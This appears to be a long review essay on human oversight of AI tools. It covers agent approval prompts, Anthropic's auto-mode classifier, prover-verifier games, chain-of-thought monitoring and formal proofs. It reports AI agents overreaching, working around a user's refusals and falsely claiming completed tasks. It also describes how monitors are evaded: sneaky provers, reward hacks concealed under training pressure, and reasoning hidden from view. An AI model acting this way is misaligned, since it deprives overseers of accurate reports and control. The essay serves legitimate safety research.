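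Results from an August 2026 experiment are less encouraging about reducing the number of approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested. One group had to review every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

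| | Approve every action | Automated check first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Overreach prompts that the person approved** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The automated check referred all seven overreach actions, so seven of the ten prompts in that group deserved a refusal. This positive predictive value of 70% is far higher than that of any drug alert discussed so far. Yet people in that group approved the overreach slightly more often than those who saw all 18 requests, so cutting harmless prompts did not make them more careful.

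The third group did worst, even though its members had written the rules themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant made its request, and then they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without interfering with the assistant's tasks, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

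People in all three groups felt highly in control, including those whose choices gave them the least protection. Someone who prefers to be asked each time may care more about keeping the decision than about its outcome. These two motives were also hard to separate among doctors who wanted legible tools.

The simulated day took about 11 minutes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not it did harm, and some participants may have been happy to get the lounge pass. Later recruits all joined the rules group, but the results were similar among the people Yan had assigned at random.

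The content of approval prompts may matter more than their number. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt instead combined the same facts into one statement of what the action would bring about, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

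This is a better result for legibility than most of those in the previous section. The added facts were about what the agent had done and would do, not how the model had reached its decision, so reviewers could compare them with the instruction. But they took time to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the statement of consequences. At 100 requests a day, 33 seconds each adds up to 55 minutes, and developers see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, makes the same point by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests a day, and has time to read each one, with a reviewer who gets 500.

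Developers already divide their attention in roughly this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of the 107 said they skimmed requests, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. The fourth prediction holds for more consequential requests, at least by developers' own account, but there is little evidence that reducing the number of requests is enough.

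### An opaque check replaces a legible one

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Until then, the default check was a person reading a command. Anthropic replaced this legible check with an opaque language model because, in its tests, the model caught more.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of the classifier. Actions that change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without it. It checks all other actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked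 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Many developers still prefer legible tools. When auto mode appeared in March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they don't behave the same way every time. He wanted a sandbox, a closed environment where fixed rules limit which files and network connections the agent can use. A user can inspect those rules, as a nurse can inspect NEWS2's, and know in advance what they forbid.

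Choosing the opaque but more accurate tool was easier here than in a hospital, partly because the gap in accuracy was much larger. At the higher threshold, eCART caught about 13% more deteriorations than NEWS, while Anthropic's classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers. The classifier also saves its users work, whereas a new warning score usually adds to a ward's work. And many developers had already given up the legible check, so they were not replacing an existing check when they adopted the classifier.

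The old check was also less legible than it looked, because the developer could read a command without being able to tell what it would do. Zhong and colleagues point out that a short, ordinary-looking command can start a script with effects that the prompt doesn't show.

Anthropic also supports the change with data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may have kept manual approval on. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

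The classifier makes mistakes too. Its first version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

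The user still makes several decisions under auto mode. The user sets the task, and the user or an administrator specifies which systems to trust, which kinds of action to forbid and which exceptions to allow. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts come back. The user also decides whether to accept the finished code.

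These decisions are fewer than the old ones and matter more, and most depend on what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier can infer. However, the return to ordinary prompts puts a person in charge at the hardest moment, after the agent has repeatedly attempted things it shouldn't and perhaps after hours when nobody was watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long reliance on automation leaves people least prepared to step in when it fails.

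### Where the clinical analogy fails

Clinicians often have information about the patient that the software lacks, or can recheck the evidence, as the chest radiologists did with their scans. A developer may have no such independent knowledge, because the agent wrote the code and she has never read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Mitchell and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow as people do less of the work themselves and lose the skills to judge it.

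Expertise in the task still helps supervisors who have it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden flaws and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The clinical findings may therefore be too optimistic for people supervising agents, because they mostly come from trained professionals overseeing work they could do themselves.

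An agent may also try to work around a refusal. It usually still has its task, so it tries something else, whereas a drug alert system doesn't look for another way to give the patient the drug after a doctor heeds the alert and cancels the order. Often the user wants the agent to do this, as when it finds a method that doesn't need access to private data. But one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

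Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission systems should let users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, counting rejected requests overstates how much control a person has. The 13.6% and 89% figures from Anthropic's experiment have the same limitation, because they measure whether a check stopped one command, not whether it prevented the outcome.

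An agent can also do something forbidden through steps that each look harmless. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient and file name look fine, but the report contains the raw invoices. The reviewer needs the file's history to catch this, whereas a doctor can usually judge a drug alert from the patient's record because it concerns one prescription. Even with the statement of consequences, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests that depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with the full log.

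The most serious difference is that a capable agent's mistakes may be concentrated where its supervisor is least likely to notice them. A drug alert is wrong because its rule is crude, and its errors have no tendency to fall where doctors would miss them. Developers, however, train agents to produce work that people accept and that passes tests, so the errors that remain tend to look right. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read also has a reason to make the resulting action look routine. Anthropic also lists the possibility that a model pursues a goal of its own, though it wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice.

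If errors were random, an organisation could estimate their rate by checking a sample. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a reviewer examines 1,000 at random. She will see about ten of the harmful ones. If she recognises all ten, she correctly estimates a rate of 1%, but if eight look harmless to her, she reports 0.2%, and examining more actions won't correct the estimate. Planted tests such as Anthropic's can measure what reviewers miss, but only for the kinds of danger that the testers thought to plant. Finding other kinds requires other evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning, which has its own problems.

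## What does it cost to make capable AI checkable?

A reviewer who can't recognise an agent's harmful actions needs evidence that is easier to check. Developers can train a model to give answers that a weaker checker can test, keep its written reasoning informative enough to monitor, or have it prove that its work meets a stated requirement. These approaches reduce accuracy or require more computing power or labour, and researchers have started to measure the size of these effects.

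### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner and colleagues tested the first approach at OpenAI in 2024, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. Leading models now solve such problems easily, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have built on the method.

The team first trained a large model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The team showed samples to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate in judging these solutions than ones the model wrote before the training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check matters most.

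To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between the large model, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and gave each a score for how convincing it was.
2. The prover practised writing solutions in one of two roles, which its prompt assigned at random. In the helpful role it had to convince the verifier of a right answer, and in the sneaky role it had to convince the verifier of a wrong one.

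The researchers then added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and started the next round with fresh copies of both models. The verifier therefore saw the tricks that had fooled its predecessor. The prover's rewards worked like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful role** | Reward, larger if more convincing | Penalty |
| **Sneaky role** | Penalty | Reward, larger if more convincing |

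Any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average got a fixed penalty, whatever its answer.

One late sneaky solution shows the kind of error the verifier had to catch. Two flatmates are splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly and explains each step, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25. The remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake, rounding up to four gallons and charging each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each.

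Kirchner and colleagues proved that this game is stable exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to a way of judging before the prover finds its best response, and that the prover is an idealised one that can write any solution. Real models don't meet these assumptions, so the researchers could only test whether training moved in the right direction.

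The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. A checker can therefore be much weaker than the system it checks, but these results suggest a limit to how much weaker.

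### What the contractors could check

The contractors never took part in the training, so the researchers could test whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

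Soundness requires people to reject the sneaky solutions too, and the evidence on this is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to check each solution and became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have become tired. If the decline was real, the training that made honest solutions easier to check also made dishonest ones harder for people to catch, since only the verifier learned from the new tricks. The same model played both the helpful and sneaky roles, so a developer would also have to be sure of getting the helpful one.

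*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable solutions were about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for those from the model trained only for correctness. This difference of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, and it is much larger than the gap between the best legible and opaque models on Caruana's pneumonia data.

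Whether checkability is worth the loss in capability depends on how much it improves checking. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 answers from each model, accepts every right answer, and catches 40% of the errors in the hard-to-read solutions and 80% of those in the checkable ones (both catch rates are invented).

| | Trained for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 80 | 60 |
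| **Errors caught** | 8 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
| **Errors accepted** | 12 | 8 |
| **Share of accepted answers that are right** | 87% | 88% |

With the checkable model, the reviewer accepts four fewer errors, but she also gets 20 fewer right answers and has to solve 32 rejected problems another way, instead of 8. The answers she accepts are hardly more reliable than those she accepts from the other model. Because the checkable model makes twice as many errors, she has to catch 70% of them just to accept no more errors than she did with the other model. If she caught 95%, she would accept only two, and the checkable model could be well worth using where an error has serious consequences.

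Kirchner and colleagues suspected their estimate of the tax was too high because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

### Separating the solver from the translator

In February 2026, Kim and Lee trained a *solver* only to get right answers, then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote each of the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check it. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

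They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 9.6% |
| **Solver alone** | 57.0% |
| **Solver and translator** | 56.9% |
| **One model trained by a version of the older method** | 22.3% |

The solver and translator together gave about one fewer right answer in 1,024 than the solver alone. A difference this small follows almost directly from the design. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly fall.

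Whether the translations were easier to check matters more, but there is little evidence on this. Kim and Lee did no tests with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The models were small and old even at the time. The solver and translator each had seven billion parameters. The verifier had 1.5 billion, about a fifth of the translator's size, which is a much narrower gap than the ones Kirchner's team studied.

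The 22.3% score also probably makes the older method look worse than it is. Kim and Lee's version did not let the model reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the low score. A fairer comparison would let the model reason privately first.

The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, and a persuasive case for a wrong answer would mislead the checker. Kim and Lee therefore turned the reward for a convincing translation into a penalty whenever the solver's answer was wrong. But outside training the translator has no labels showing which answers are wrong, so it can only write less convincing proofs for the ones it has learned to recognise.

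The translation is an added explanation, as defined in the first section, so it need not describe how the solver found the answer. Rudin's objection to such explanations has less force here because the checker is testing the solution itself. If every step of a maths solution holds, the answer is right even if the solver reached it another way. A translation is much less useful when nobody can test the steps. "The patient's breathing rate has risen, so she will probably deteriorate" is easy to read, but a nurse can confirm only that the breathing rate has risen.

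Both methods also need training problems with known answers. Developers can get these for school maths, but not for many of the questions they would most like a superhuman system to answer. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to be checkable on problems with known answers would also be checkable on problems without them, but they didn't test this.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

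A developer can also leave the model's answers unchanged and have a second AI system, a monitor, read the model's written reasoning. In earlier OpenAI work, *CoT Monitoring*, the older model GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model during training. It was much better at spotting reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

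OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) set out to measure how well this works, using 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- In *intervention* tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model.
- In *process* tests, the model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning.
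- In *outcome* tests, the researchers can tell from the result what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying its sensitivity by its specificity. A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that raises the alarm every time scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it allows a fair comparison between models that cheat at different rates.

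For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee that most alarms are real. A monitor with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 0.98, but if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, it raises about ten false alarms for each real one, much as drug alerts do.

Intervention tests need a more complicated score because the model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it guesses among four options without the hint, so it picks any particular one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted answer 85% of the time. The researchers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, from which they can conclude that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. The score can therefore overstate a monitor's sensitivity, because a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets a perfect score even though the hint caused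 94% of them.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than those that read only its actions and final outputs, and models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitors did badly on a test of whether a model's moral judgements shifted to please the user. They also missed cases in which a model falsely reported that it had done a task after its tools had failed. Monitoring works best on misbehaviour that takes some planning, and Guan and colleagues point out that this kind of lie is simple, so the model probably doesn't need to reason about it in writing.

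OpenAI trained a family of models to find out how a model's size affects monitoring, using about 100 times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how long a model reasons before it answers, and compared models that did equally well on tests of maths, science and programming. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without putting it into words.

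A developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller one would be nearly as capable and easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for both the extra computing power this takes and the small loss of capability.

This tax looks much smaller than the legibility tax of 2024, but it provides a different kind of check. A monitor that reads the reasoning may detect that a model cheated, but it doesn't establish that an honest answer is correct. The comparison starts from a large model running at low effort, and a developer who needs that model at full effort may find that no smaller one can match it. The size of the tax is also uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them differed noticeably from the others. The comparison also leaves out the time users wait for the smaller model to finish.

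Developers can gain some monitorability later, only when they need it, by asking a model follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. This improved detection, and repeating the question improved it further. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that an investigator who accuses a model of misconduct would learn more from its reasoning than from its answer.

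### Can the reasoning stay informative?

The tax stays low only as long as models keep putting useful information in their reasoning. In an encouraging early result, OpenAI followed two of its large training runs and saw no lasting fall in monitorability. One test appeared to show a decline late in training, but *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced it to noise. By that stage the model had almost stopped misbehaving on the test, so the monitor lost marks for missing misbehavior that wasn't there. OpenAI says it will report monitorability for its new frontier reasoning models as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring for safety.

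A model that could control its reasoning could also disguise it on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models by asking them to reason in a particular way, for example without certain words or entirely in lowercase. They complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing. Telling them that they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. They complied less when they reasoned for longer, so the longer reasoning that comes with the monitorability tax may also make deliberate disguise harder. However, following instructions like these is only a very rough proxy for hiding a plan.

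That range no longer covers every model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

New designs could also move the reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report, based on a story in The Information, that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. A model of this kind runs the same internal layers repeatedly before producing the next word, so it can think for longer without writing more. The report predates the model's release and doesn't measure how much harder monitoring would become. If models did most of their reasoning this way, monitors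 would have to rely mainly on actions and outputs, and Guan and colleagues found that monitorability was generally quite low when monitors did this.

### Training on the written reasoning

Developers can also damage the reasoning by training on it. If training penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and training rewards both equally.

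Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, so anyone who judged the model by what it wrote would have thought it was becoming more honest. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

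As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period early in training and did not mention 112 of them. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the suspicious features, it would take 1,260 in a similar period at the end of training and not mention 459. A monitor would then have about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts to find, and less text to help it catch the rest.

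The best evidence that this pressure was responsible comes from a similar run in which Google no longer applied it to the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure also caused the extra shortcuts, because models can learn to take more of them during training anyway. The run was also small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

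Guan and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced a similar effect by rewarding one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became far shorter and eventually contained filler words such as "Weasel", and monitorability dropped sharply. They penalised another model only when it mentioned one of three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell a little on one of the 13 evaluations and hardly at all on the others, probably because those topics seldom came up in training. A developer who ran only a few tests could easily miss a narrow mistake like this.

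Kirchner's team also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, regardless of whether the answer was right. With a weak enough verifier, the prover learned to write persuasive nonsense, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Their main method avoided this by rewarding the helpful prover only when its answer matched the known one. Without that check, a model rewarded for reasoning that merely looks acceptable learns what the grader likes to read. Prescribers in Alabama similarly learned to pick whichever option would close an alert when they were required to fill in a reason box.

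OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on its models' reasoning so that the reasoning stays informative. The drawback is that a developer who reads about a planned shortcut must not simply punish the model for writing it down.

Kim and Lee's design could keep the two kinds of text separate. A monitor could read the solver's rough, unrewarded reasoning, while the user checked a clean version written by the translator. But Guan and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's final answers sometimes changes its reasoning too. Nobody has yet tested whether a separate translator would prevent this.

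### Proofs that a machine checks

For some work, an ordinary program can do the checking, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the work is. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a piece of software must do, and then a proof in a formal language that the software meets it. A small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

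A proof checker would have rejected the paint solution because "1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25" is false under the rules of arithmetic, however well the surrounding sentences read. Proof checkers come close to perfect soundness, closer than the trained verifiers did, whether the prover is helpful or sneaky. The person relying on the proof doesn't need to understand it or know anything about the system that wrote it.

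The main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If a language model wrote the proofs, much of that labour could disappear.

Requiring machine-checked proofs adds work but doesn't reduce accuracy. A developer can use the most capable model available to search for a proof, even if it is also the least legible, and keep only a proof that passes the check. An opaque tool can therefore produce a result that is more trustworthy than a careful person's reading of the same code.

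Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could never cover so many cases. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 16-byte inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10²² years.

Each qualification in that claim marks something the proof doesn't check. The proof doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once, inputs above the size limit, or uses of the library that the test programs don't include. A program with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer or leak a password. Proofs about software also generally assume that the hardware behaves as described. If someone had to fix a bug to complete the proof, the proof applies to the fixed version and doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

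The specification can be wrong. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of patients by risk, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. The specification must also require every patient on the original list to appear in the result exactly once. A person can read those two requirements in a few seconds without looking at the program or the proof. But the specification for a large system may run to many pages, and if an AI system writes that too, someone still has to judge whether it describes what the developer wants.

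Many of the decisions in earlier sections have no specification that a checker could use. A hospital could have a machine-checked proof that its software adds up NEWS2 correctly for every possible set of measurements, but no proof could establish that a patient who scores 3 will be safe until morning. A proof could also guarantee that an agent's command deletes files only inside one folder, but the user would still have to know whether she needed those files.

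## Does preferring legible tools strengthen or weaken human control?

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a legible tool gives people more control over decisions such as whether to grant parole or which of two treatments to choose. No proof checker can verify these decisions, so someone has to judge each case, and an organisation has to decide what kind of tool to give that person. The disagreement is partly about what counts as control. A reviewer who has the last word on every case may still let most errors through, and a prisoner who can appeal against a decision has some control over it without using the tool.

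### Tools that people can challenge and correct

Rudin starts with the people a tool judges, such as Glenn Rodriguez, whom a parole board turned down because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which staff enter into a survey. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the surveys will contain a mistake. For 130 inputs the figure is 73% (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% for a rule that uses three inputs. Some of these mistakes change the score, so two people with identical histories can get different decisions.

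A prisoner who finds a wrong entry also has to show that it affected the result. If the tool is a short list of rules, his lawyer can put in the correct value and read off the new result. The COMPAS formula is secret, so he would depend on the company for this. The company could publish the formula, but Rudin thinks the market discourages this, since a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits to a simple model that anyone can use.

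Judges could also make better use of a formula they can read. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to weigh the crime's seriousness herself.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports Rudin's conclusion that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision until someone has shown that no legible model can match its accuracy.

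Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, focus more on how a tool affects the doctor's own judgement. A doctor engages critically with a tool when she examines the reasons for its advice, compares them with her own and decides whether to change her mind. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes the treatment. She could have reached the same treatment by deferring to an opaque model, but she would not have learned about the risk, and she could not have spotted a case where the model gave ethnicity too much weight.

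Lim and colleagues think a doctor who disagrees with an accurate opaque model faces a dilemma. If she keeps to her own plan, she knowingly chooses the option that is more likely to be wrong. If she defers, she acts against her own judgement without knowing what is wrong with it, and can't fully explain the decision to her patient. They also worry that doctors who always defer will lose the ability to tell when the model is mistaken. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) similarly worries that junior clinicians, who tend to defer to a model, may not become experts if they never see what its advice is based on.

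Lim and colleagues call critical engagement only one reason among others, which a gain in accuracy could outweigh. They think it matters less in emergencies, when nobody has time to examine a model's reasons. They also count opaque tools as "transparent" if they come with a very faithful added explanation, although they concede that such explanations may be impossible for the best models.

The claim about skill needs more evidence. A nurse who adds up NEWS2 scores all day practises using a chart rather than her judgement. Some participants in the apartment experiments began to reproduce the formula they had learned. Lim and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but the benefit depended on the type of explanation and the task. They recommend better design and more training in how AI works where explanations have failed to protect clinicians, as in the study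 by Jabbour and colleagues.

### A reviewer who only feels in charge

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Many assume that a person who can overrule an algorithm will correct its mistakes, but he finds that most of the evidence contradicts this.

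In several parts of the United States, judges often overrule risk assessment tools that recommend releasing defendants before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted a live facial recognition system too much, and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. However, Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

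Green's larger worry is that a human reviewer makes a poor tool seem safe. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is unnecessary if it may only confirm what the judge would have decided anyway. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the court's worries about errors and due process still apply. Human review also lets an agency's leaders blame front-line workers when a tool those workers didn't choose fails.

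Most of Green's evidence concerns oversight in general and does not compare legible tools with opaque ones. It still matters here because policymakers often prescribe transparency to make oversight "meaningful", and Green cites experiments, including the one on apartment prices, in which transparency did not help people catch errors. An agency could easily approve a weak tool because its staff can understand how it works.

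Choosing a simpler but less accurate tool may harm patients. The philosopher Alex John London, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm reason to expect benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks hospitals should judge AI tools as they judge other treatments, by testing whether they work.

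*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review led by Blackman, compares opaque tools with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors consult them and are free to depart from them. The review argues that doctors can treat an opaque tool's output the same way.

The comparison shows that doctors often act without strong evidence, but a guideline is still legible. A doctor who reads "reduce the dose if kidney function is below 50" can see that her patient is an exception, even if the 50 was an expert's guess. With an opaque tool, she may have excellent evidence that it works on average but no way to see that this patient is an exception. Better evidence would improve the guideline, but it would not help her recognize exceptions when she uses the tool.

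Blackman's review also includes a mathematical argument. Legible models are a subset of all possible models, so the best legible model can equal the best model overall but never outperform it. Rudin could accept this and still prefer legible models for two reasons. The best legible model may perform as well as the best model overall. Developers also never search through every possible model, so they may do better with one whose flaws they can see.

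Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy isn't the same as benefit to patients. If doctors ignore opaque tools, even out of prejudice, designers have a reason to build legible ones. This argument uses the break-even calculation from the section on accuracy, and it depends on how doctors behave. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people rejected algorithms more often when they seemed opaque, but clinicians responded to most alerts from TREWS despite its opacity.

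Hatherley and colleagues also cite pathologists who wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, and who did not need it to be very accurate because they would look for themselves. They infer that such users may value understanding a tool's reasons above its accuracy. The example seems to support preferring tools with checkable outputs more than preferring legible tools, since a pathologist can examine the marked area without knowing why the tool marked it.

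### What the overseer adds

A simple model shows how much depends on the numbers. All the inputs here are invented. A legible tool is right 80% of the time. Its overseer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its right answers. An opaque tool is right 92% of the time, and its overseer corrects 10% of its errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. For every 100 decisions:

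| | Legible tool | Opaque tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 80 | 92 |
| **Errors corrected** | 10 of 20 | 0.8 of 8 |
| **Right answers wrongly overruled** | 8 of 80 | 4.6 of 92 |
| **Right in the end** | 82 | 88.2 |
| **Wrong in the end** | 18 | 11.8 |

The overseer of the legible tool corrects more than 12 times as many errors as the overseer of the opaque tool, so anyone watching them would think she had more control. But 6.2 more people in every 100 end up with a wrong decision under her oversight. She improves her tool's accuracy by two points, while the other overseer lowers the opaque tool's accuracy by 3.8 points. The organisation would therefore get the highest average accuracy by using the opaque tool without an overseer.

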